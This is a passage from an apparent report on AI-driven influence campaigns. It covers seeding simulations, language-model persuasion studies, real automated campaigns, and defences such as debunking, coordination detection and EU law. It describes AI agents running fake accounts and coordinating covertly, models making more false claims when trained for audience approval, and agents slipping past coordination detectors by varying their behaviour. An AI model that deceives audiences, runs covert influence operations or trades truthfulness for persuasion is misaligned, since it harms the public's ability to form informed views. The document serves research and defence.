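In simulations, becoming active usually means seeing a message, accepting it and starting to pass it on in one step. But real people may share a claim to mock it, or believe it and tell nobody. Mønsted and colleagues measured retweets, so their experiment shows what makes people share a hashtag but not whether the hashtag persuades them to get a flu shot.

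Even in DRIM, which separates reading from sharing, every message a user reads can affect their opinion. Suppose a campaign's posts appear in 10,000 feeds, 2,000 people read them, 40 share them and 10 change their minds. A researcher could report any of these numbers as the campaign's reach, and the largest is 1,000 times the smallest.

The best-documented case is the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined the feeds of 1,496 American users with surveys of the same people's opinions in April and shortly before the vote. They estimate that posts from the Russian accounts could have appeared in the feeds of 32 million Americans.

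One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured its preferred candidate. In the final month, an average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

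Most exposure to the Russian accounts' posts came through retweets by ordinary users rather than through following the accounts. The share from these retweets rose to between 75% and 80% by election day. In this respect, the case resembles the simulations, in which ordinary users spread a message beyond its seeds.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated change in the vote for Donald Trump was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval: −1.15 to +0.78).

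This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out every effect that might matter in a close election. The top of the interval is about equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, although Hillary Clinton would have had to win other states too. The researchers didn't assign exposure at random, so other differences between people could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one. They counted posts that appeared in people's feeds, whether or not people read them. The study doesn't cover other platforms, the content of images and videos, or the release of hacked material. It also can't show whether hearing about the campaign damaged people's trust in the election.

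The study's main limit as evidence about the choice of seeds is that it can measure only the audience the campaign actually had. Eady and colleagues note that the relationship might have differed if other people had seen the posts. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have done better, but experiments with ordinary political advertising suggest the gain would be small. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements changed people's positions on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations, and a combined analysis that estimated the effect of targeted campaign advertising on votes at 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

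### Which simulated findings are likely to hold?

The finding most likely to hold on real platforms is that a seed's value depends on the other seeds. Whether a campaign should spread its seeds out or place them close together depends on how people respond to repeated messages, and that response can differ between messages.

The differences between seeding methods are less likely to hold. They would also be hard to detect on a real platform, because chance and content so strongly affect how far a message spreads. Suppose one method reaches 20% more people than another on average, and the standard deviation across campaigns is about equal to the average. A researcher would need about 400 campaigns with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An agent can play that many simulated games within hours, but a researcher can't rerun a real campaign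 over a town's vote on a tram line.

How much hidden links matter probably depends on the campaign's aim. A single campaign with a few dozen seeds and an easily shared message may lose little by choosing seeds at random or asking people to name a friend. Hidden links should matter more to a party that has only two or three seeds, needs several contacts to persuade each person, or has to get ahead of a rumour.

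Results about who wins a contest of opinions are the most sensitive to the choice of opinion model, as DRIM's own comparison of these models showed. Starnini and colleagues say that work to connect opinion models more closely to data is still under way. None of the field studies here tracked people's beliefs closely enough to test DRIM's models.

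## What would learning agents add to manipulation campaigns?

In most simulations so far, a campaign's agent only has to pick a user. If the agent seeds Nora, she adopts the message and starts passing it on. A real campaign would have to write something that appeals to Nora, send it from an account she pays attention to, choose a good moment, and learn from her response. Seeding agents do not do most of this, but language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to produce new text, can do much of it.

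| Task | Seeding agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Their main job, usually through a menu of heuristics | Can pick whom to answer or re-share, but rarely train for it |
| Writing messages | No | Yes |
| Running accounts | No | Yes, with software that lets them post and reply |
| Timing | Some learn when to spend their budget | Can decide at each step whether to post |
| Adjusting to feedback | Learn from supporters counted in simulation | Can read the replies, or train on them |

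A campaign manipulates people if it deceives them about the facts or about who is speaking. In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for example, accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. Seeding agents and language models are not manipulative in themselves. Both tram campaigns could use a seeding agent to pick residents and a language model to draft honest leaflets.

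Language models probably save a campaign more labour than seeding agents do. According to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong et al., 2026), automated accounts in earlier influence operations repeated themselves and were bad at conversation, while human operators were more plausible but slow and expensive. Choosing targets never took as much work. A program can rank a whole network by number of links in seconds, and random selection sometimes works nearly as well. A seeding agent therefore has to improve on methods that already take little work.

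### Simulated campaigns that use language

*Synthetic Social Media Influence Experimentation* (Jin and Guo, 2024) was an early attempt to combine language models with reinforcement learning. It simulates a network of 20 users who argue about drug use or about a society without gender, and GPT-3.5 writes their posts. Users who express similar opinions for several steps tend to follow each other. In some runs, users also unfollow people they disagree with. One user is a reinforcement-learning agent that has five steps to gain followers.

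The program scores a post by measuring how well a language model predicts two sentences that could follow it, one calling a society without gender a good idea and the other calling it a bad idea. It uses perplexity, which is higher for less probable sentences. If the perplexity is 20 for the "good idea" sentence and 30 for the other, the post's score is 30/(20 + 30) = 0.6, where 1 is full support.

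The agent uses Q-learning to pick one of five stances, from strongly against to strongly in favour, and the program posts a random text with that stance from a collection of real debate posts. Jin and Guo found that training worked much better with these ready-made texts than when the language model wrote the agent's posts.

With training, the agent's gain rose from one follower to two or three. It learned more steadily when it followed everyone from the start, which let it see all their opinions. However, users follow people who agree with them, so an agent can gain followers by posting what most users already think. Jin and Guo compare the agent with a baseline that gains no followers. An agent that always posted the most common opinion would have been a harder baseline to beat, and any followers it gained would not have come from changing people's minds.

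*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models write posts and decide whom to follow, answer and re-share. Ten campaign agents promote a candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated ordinary users, half of whom lean towards the campaign's view. The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their shared goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also planned together every five rounds. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

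| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates works nearly as well as planning with them. This holds for the links among the campaign agents but less so for their effect on others, since knowing teammates accounts for only about 60% of the total rise in re-shares and cascade size. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt that names the teammates also includes explicit instructions to coordinate, so the names alone may not explain the change.

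The campaign got more re-shares without reaching a more varied audience. It had one agent for every four ordinary users, which would mean 1,000 accounts in the town of 4,000. The researchers also point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign.

IO Factory, the system that Olejnik and colleagues built, is much larger. In its main experiments, 1,000 campaign accounts try to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, while a manager program reviews progress and sends the accounts guidance. The campaign goes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. Each of 13 runs with a campaign has a matched run without one, which shows how opinions would have changed anyway.

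On an opinion scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. In a separate experiment, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with a campaign account. In the first experiment, the program processed about 50 exposures per civilian for each topic, including exposures to other civilians' posts.

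A formula determines how much each exposure to a post changes a civilian's opinion. A language model first assesses the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness. The program then multiplies the persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors, including one that shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before. This formula almost guarantees that a campaign whose posts push in one direction will move opinion somewhat towards its goal, and the size of the movement depends on the numbers the designers chose. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real persuasion. The system is more useful for tracing which posts produced a simulated change.

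None of these three simulations combines an agent that learns to choose seed users with a language model that writes the messages, and none includes a rival campaign. Jin and Guo's agent learns over 500 games, but it chooses a stance rather than a person. The other two systems choose people to interact with, but they rely on instructions and recent results rather than a policy trained over many games.

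Training time is one obstacle to combining them. A round in Orlando and colleagues' simulation takes about an hour, so a game of 50 rounds takes about two days. Ali and colleagues trained one of their seeding agents on 100,000 games, which would take over 500 years at that speed. An agent could instead learn in a simple simulation and then move to one that uses language, but its policy might not work there.

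### How persuasive are language models?

In the largest experiments, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then chat with a language model that argues for it. The effect is the difference between their average agreement afterwards and that of a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran such experiments with 76,977 British adults and also tested whether training could make models more persuasive. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. A seeding agent uses its Q-table in much the same way, to choose the action with the highest predicted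 value. In the persuasion experiment, the state is the conversation so far and the actions are the draft replies.

This method added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of one small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model from August 2024. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

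A written instruction could increase persuasion as much as the training. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the conversation to the person added only 0.4. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other researchers disagree about tailoring, and cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. If tailoring adds little, a campaign gains little from knowing each target well.

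Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

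Most of the effect had faded when the same researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still increased them.

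The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Seed users also have to act, by passing on a campaign's message, so a campaign looking for them may do best to approach existing supporters. However, the experiments didn't measure sharing, and signing a petition takes less commitment than promoting a tram line for weeks.

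Language models have a moderate advantage over ordinary campaigning. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models moved opinions by 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. It also reports that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

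Persuasion by conversation is hard to scale because people have to agree to take part. Hackenburg's teams paid the participants in all their conversation experiments. Suppose 2% of the town's 4,000 residents, or 80 people, agree to chat with the tram campaign's model, and the chats move them by 12.9 points. The town's average opinion rises by 0.26 points, and some months later only 0.04 of that is left. Persuasion training worth another 2.3 points would raise the immediate figure to 0.30, while getting twice as many people to chat would raise it to 0.52. Better targeting could therefore help a campaign more than a better persuader, if it found people willing to talk.

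### Does competing for an audience make models less truthful?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Another model played the audience, using 20 personas to compare messages about the same product, candidate or news event. Training made the writer more likely to produce the kind of message that most personas chose. In a second version, the writer also learned to predict the audience's comments.

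The next table shows how often harmful content appeared before and after the second version. A third model checked each message against the facts it was supposed to be based on.

| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
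| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. Still, harmful content increased in 18 of the paper's 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. None of the increases was larger than about three percentage points.

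The competing messages in training came from the same model, so the experiment shows what happens when an audience selects messages, but not whether a separate rival that is also learning would make things worse. Only the sales task included a test with real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar side effect in their 2025 persuasion experiments, which used conversations with real people. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. But telling a model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds.

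This is a problem for models in which a true party competes with a false party. DRIM assumes that the true party's message stays true however hard the party competes. If a health agency trained a language model on audience reactions, the model might win more people over while making more false claims. The audience might not notice. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

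### The warning about AI swarms

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns that swarms could imitate human social behaviour and manipulate the beliefs of whole populations. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* names "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. If many invented people appear to agree, real people may change their opinions or their sense of what is normal.

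Complex contagion explains why this could work. Suppose Dev will support the tram only after hearing from two supporters. A seeding agent would have to persuade two of his contacts. A swarm could provide the two supporters itself, adding users and links to the graph instead of choosing among those already there. Mønsted and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with 39 automated Twitter accounts, before language models could hold a convincing conversation.

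But the invented supporters can influence Dev only if he sees their posts. New accounts have no followers, and most posts reach few people. Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing their contest between models and debaters, point out that pieces of online content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. They also expect platforms to tighten checks on who can hold an account. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says whether these campaigns affect public opinion remains an open question. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues themselves say that the impact of swarms isn't predetermined.

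A campaign may, however, aim to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs. It describes research on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in which researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. A campaign like this could succeed even if a study of people's beliefs, such as the one by Eady and colleagues, found no effect.

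IO Factory's results show why a campaign's effects on opinions and on what people post about should be measured separately. Its campaign shifted opinions about Russia and about eating insects by the same amount, but by the end, 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about Russia and only 1.0% were about insects.

### What have real campaigns automated?

In some real campaigns, AI agents have done more than write posts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* report from September, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of AI agents based on open Chinese models set up fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages, with little human involvement. The officials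 called this one of the first cases in which agents using such models handled every stage of a campaign.

The number of agents indicates how much effort went into the campaigns, not how many people they reached, and the reporters describe the campaigns as crude. The officials spoke anonymously, so their account is harder to check.

Other cases involve less automation. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* calls the video Russia-linked and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Voters who asked a chatbot about Talarico could therefore encounter the story even if nobody they followed had shared the video.

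Large numbers of accounts are also easy to mistake for large audiences. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. If each account had attracted one real reader, the network would have had a smaller audience than many individual celebrities have.

None of these operations required a learned policy for choosing seed users. Agents can open accounts, post and coordinate with a simple rule about whom to approach, or no rule at all. The cases are evidence that campaigns have automated writing and account management, but not that anyone has used reinforcement learning to choose seed users.

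### Could a campaign learn whom to target?

An agent could certainly learn to choose targets from real responses. Advertisers already leave much of this choice to platforms' learning systems, which decide who sees an advertisement partly from how earlier viewers reacted. A covert campaign would have to learn from reactions to its own accounts, and it would need many of them. Suppose 1.0% of users in one group respond to a message and 1.2% in another. The campaign would have to contact about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The town has only 4,000 users, but a national campaign could reach that many people, especially if language models made each contact cheap. Language models could thus let a seeding agent, which now practices only in simulation, learn from real users.

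Choosing what to reward is the harder problem. The agents in DRIM are rewarded for the number of supporters or the strength of supporters' beliefs. A real campaign can't observe either, so it would have to count likes, replies, shares or new followers instead. An agent rewarded for gaining followers may just repeat popular opinions, as Jin and Guo's could. Rewarding shares may do little to change minds, since in the petition experiments a strategy's effect on opinions did not correlate with its effect on signatures.

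Such an agent would probably also gradually focus on people who already agree with the campaign, because they are the most likely to respond. Its response figures would improve each week even as undecided residents heard nothing from it. It might still affect a close vote if the supporters it reached would otherwise have stayed at home.

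## What can platforms, defenders and the law do?

The DRIM papers propose using the same method for defence. A health agency, a fact-checking group or the platform itself could train an agent to choose seed users, just as a false party can. The defender's agent would place accurate information where it protects or wins back the most people.

### One method for both sides

In the first version of DRIM, Zhang and colleagues give both parties the same state, heuristics, learning method and kind of reward. The program does not compare messages with the facts. One party is "true" only because its seeds start with the opinion labeled true, so anyone who swapped the labels would have an agent for spreading false information.

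Any improvement to an agent that spreads true opinions also improves one that spreads false opinions, so publishing it gives neither side a lasting advantage. Publication probably adds little danger for now, because known campaigns have managed without a learned policy. Defenders' real advantages are outside the algorithm, since a platform can see the whole network and may notice a rumour early, and a health agency may already have the public's trust.

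### Learning whom to ask for help

In *Harnessing Network Effect for Fake News Mitigation*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to pick "debunkers", users who post true news while a false story is spreading. The agent picks one debunker at each stage until its budget runs out.

In this simulation, if a user has received x more false items than true ones, their chance of believing the story is 1/(1 + e^−(x − m)). Users with more followers have a higher m, which makes them harder to convince. A user with m = 2 who has received three false items and one true one has a 50% chance of believing the story. A second true item lowers the chance to 27%, and a third lowers it to zero because the false items no longer outnumber the true ones. The same rule in reverse lets believers recover.

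The debunkers' effects overlap, so the agent can't measure how much each one helped. Its only feedback is the number of people who believe the story at the end. Xu and colleagues therefore have it imitate its own most successful past campaigns and avoid choices that were common in its worst ones. It also receives a running summary of what it has seen and done in the current campaign.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent on two Facebook friendship networks and on artificial Twitter networks of 250 to 2,500 users. It beat the other methods in most settings, but not with the smallest budgets. Picking the users with the most followers worked much better on one Facebook network than on the other. PPO, the learning method in DRIM, did consistently worse than choosing debunkers at random. They suspect that PPO struggles when the only reward comes at the end. DRIM avoids this problem by counting supporters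 every round, which a real health agency couldn't do.

All these results assume that the chosen users cooperate. One rival method picks whoever is spreading the false story most actively, and the program immediately turns that person into a debunker. *Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its agent can lock the most central users into the accurate opinion for the whole simulation, whatever they hear. Locking in the top 10% would mean 400 people in the town. A real defender would have to ask them, and many would refuse, so the simulated gains are probably larger than real ones.

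### Who decides what is true?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent depends on someone else to establish which posts are true. This is easy for a claim about where to vote, but impossible for a prediction that a new tram line will ruin the high street. Errors also matter more once an agent acts on them. If a fact-checker labels 1,000 claims false and is right about 95% of them, the agent will campaign against 50 true claims as skilfully as it does against the 950 false ones.

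Defenders can reduce this risk by acting only on claims that public evidence can settle, publishing that evidence and letting people appeal. It also matters who runs the agent, because a town council that wants the tram, for example, shouldn't decide which criticisms of the tram are false.

Another objection is that corrective seeding can itself be manipulative. If a health agency secretly recruits Nora, her followers will take her post for a spontaneous opinion. Even if the message is true, the agency has deceived them about who is behind it. The remedy is for Nora to agree and for her post to say that the agency asked her to share it. Labelling the post may make it less persuasive, but the simulations can't show by how much, because their users never learn who recruited a seed. However, people who discover a hidden campaign may distrust the agency's next warning.

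The audience's consent matters too, because an agent that looks for people likely to believe a rumour has to profile their opinions. A platform could let users choose whether to receive targeted corrections, or it could show the same correction to everyone who saw the original post, which requires no profiling.

### Do corrections arrive in time?

DRIM's true party probably did badly under two of its opinion models because corrections came late. Data from X show that real correction systems can also be slow.

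On X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if enough raters find it helpful, including people who usually disagree with each other. This lets users decide which corrections appear, but it takes time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found a median of 10.4 hours between a post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Nearly 88% of notes never reached a verdict. In a larger set of 48,295 health notes, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that raters judged only 10.1% helpful.

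If half of a post's remaining views occur in each five-hour period, 91% of its views will occur before a note that takes 17.6 hours to appear.

Other users react much faster. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of the misleading posts it studied had a fact-checking comment within two hours. In the example above, about three quarters of the views would come after that. Readers may not see these comments, and some may be wrong, but the comments could alert a platform to posts that need review. In a small comparison, fact-checking comments made up about 20% of comments on posts with a proposed note that never appeared, and 1.5% on posts that had no notes.

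A note also seems to do little to change the behaviour of the post's author. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used data from October 2022 to June 2024 to compare people whose posts received a public note with people whose similar posts had only a proposed note that stayed hidden. The note may still help readers, but a defender can't count on a corrected seed user to stop posting misleading content.

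Even a permanent correction can fail if people also listen to each other. In *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (2026), each simulated person's opinion depends on the facts, their own preference and their contacts' opinions. When the facts influence people more than preference does, the most stable arrangement has everyone leaning towards the truth. However, people linked in a ring can settle into a less stable arrangement in which some remain wrong because their neighbours keep reinforcing the error. A defender might therefore do better to reach several neighbours at once than to correct people one by one.

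Another way to avoid responding too late is to warn people in advance, which researchers call prebunking. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) studies whom to warn, using a version of the independent cascade model. Each user who receives the false message either believes and shares it, with some probability, or recognises the error and shares a correction. A user who hears the correction first never believes the false message. The paper acknowledges that real people may reject a correction that conflicts with their ideology, but leaves this out of the model. The benefit of choosing the right people therefore depends on the assumption that warnings always work.

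Field evidence suggests a much smaller effect. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues reported an experiment with short YouTube advertisements that explained common manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. Viewers were about 5% better than non-viewers at recognising a technique, based on a single question asked within a day. The experiment didn't measure whether viewers later believed or shared fewer false claims. Such warnings still have a practical advantage over corrections, because the defender doesn't have to guess what the next rumour will be or where it will start.

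### How do platforms find coordinated accounts?

Besides countering a false message with corrective seeding, platforms can look for the accounts behind it. Early detectors assessed each account separately. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), attention then shifted to groups because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run. The main assumption behind group detection, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), is that genuine users show some individuality. If many accounts share the same links at the same times in similar words, they may be working together.

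A detector first measures how similar each pair of accounts is. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, does this for timing by dividing the day into ten-minute windows. Suppose one account posts in eight windows and another in seven, with six in common. Together they used nine different windows, so their similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. The study treats anything above 0.5 as a sign of coordination. A detector can also compare wording and links, connect the pairs of accounts that are unusually alike, and look for groups with many connections between them.

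Similar behaviour among accounts doesn't prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that memes, hashtags and other viral trends also make people act alike. If 60 members of a tram supporters' club openly post the same leaflet on the evening before the vote, their posts will match in timing, content and links. To call the accounts inauthentic, a platform also needs evidence that they hide who runs them, such as log-in records that outsiders can't see.

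### What does an accuracy figure mean?

If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts belong to a covert campaign, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 900 campaign accounts and 1,980 genuine ones. Only 31% of its flags will be right. Its overall accuracy will be nearly 98%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

Three measures are more informative. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, is 31% here. Recall, the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector flags, is 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that it flags, is 2%. Precision depends heavily on how common the campaign's accounts are. If they made up half of all accounts, the same detector would have a precision of 98%.

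*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for accounts with a hidden common operator on a real platform for AI agents. The researchers used four signals: very high posting volume, rapid bursts, duplicated text and synchronised posts. At least one signal flagged 115,232 of the 174,458 accounts. Bursts and duplicated text produced almost all the flags, while synchronised posting flagged only 27 accounts. The researchers checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct.

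This figure is high partly because the method flagged two thirds of the platform. If 6% of all flags were wrong, the detector flagged about 6,900 genuine accounts, or at least 10% of the genuine ones. If it flagged 10% of genuine accounts on a platform where 1% of accounts were coordinated, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. That error rate would differ among human users, who rarely post three times within two seconds. The check covered only flagged accounts, so it doesn't show how many coordinated ones the detector missed.

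The result can also depend on the definition. *Agents in the Wild* also used four signals, but its signals included similar account names and agents replying to themselves. At least one of the four appeared in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. The two studies covered different accounts, but the gap between 14% and 66% is a reason to check what a study counted before comparing percentages.

Older detection signals are less reliable when agents vary their behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes coordinated accounts that adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities. *TeleTwin* also cites a test called BotSim, in which detectors trained on traditional data were less accurate on a simulated botnet that used language models. If recall in the example fell from 90% to 50%, the platform would miss 500 of the campaign's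 accounts instead of 100, and precision would fall to 20%.

Some signals may remain useful for detection longer than identical text does. *Beyond Disinformation* reports that accounts built with recent AI tools still resemble each other in content, timing or network links. The campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, for example, linked densely to one another. A detector can also compare an account with its own past and flag sudden changes in behaviour. Each new signal needs testing on ordinary users, who also change jobs, interests and habits.

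Precision should affect how a platform responds. Deleting every flagged account in the first example would silence 1,980 genuine people. The platform could instead stop recommending the accounts to strangers while staff review them, or ask their owners to verify themselves. It could then delete only those with stronger evidence against them.

### Who should see the graph?

Platforms could also make seeding harder by hiding users' connections. This protects privacy and forces an outside campaign to guess the connections or probe for them slowly. But it also takes away the data that outside researchers need to find covert campaigns and check a platform's claims about them.

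Limits on data access may hinder researchers more than attackers. An attacker needs only a few good seeds, and in some settings choosing seeds at random and adding a few extra would work nearly as well. A researcher looking for coordination has to compare accounts with each other, and a random tenth of all accounts includes only about one in a hundred pairs. In a campaign with 40 accounts, the researcher would see about eight of the 780 pairs.

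Platforms can give vetted researchers access to data under security rules while keeping the full graph private. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes this approach for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualified researchers can study publicly accessible data if their work concerns risks to the EU. They need approval to access non-public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* reports that the rules on this access came into force on October 29, 2025.

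The European Commission has enforced the part on public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first decision of this kind under the DSA. According to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*, the violations involved deceptive blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and restrictions on researchers. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for more transparency and better access (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, which could lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

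Some US politicians call this enforcement censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how House Republicans published the Commission's reasons for the fine and presented them as a secret censorship decision. The Commission fined X for violations involving deceptive design and access to information, not for hosting particular opinions.

### What EU law requires

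Article 34 of the DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how fake accounts and automated use contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, such as changing their ranking systems.

These duties apply to the platform, not the campaign, and a local network with 4,000 users is far too small to be covered. In December 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over election risks, including coordinated manipulation, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. In May 2026, it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. The fine shows that the Commission enforces the duty, but because the case concerned illegal products, it doesn't show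 what the Commission would require of a platform facing a seeding campaign.

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2, 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if three conditions are met. The AI system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, these must materially distort people's behaviour or be meant to, and there must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. An agent that only ranks users probably doesn't meet the first condition. Fake residents run by a language model might, but the other two could be difficult to prove when researchers struggle to detect any effect on opinions.

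The Act also classifies AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk. It exempts systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics. A seeding agent that gives staff a list of names could fall under this exception, although a court might see choosing whom to influence as more than logistics. The high-risk rules don't apply to these systems yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027.

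The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to follow them. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Providers of systems on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks.

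Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign whose staff approve its posts might therefore not need to label the text.

Article 50 could cover accounts that chat with voters. Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines lists bots on social networks among the systems that can fall under the article, and recommendation algorithms among those that don't. A program that chooses seeds without contacting anyone seems closer to a recommendation algorithm. According to Conventus Law, a platform that only distributes AI-generated content doesn't have the same duties under the draft as someone who uses AI to make it.

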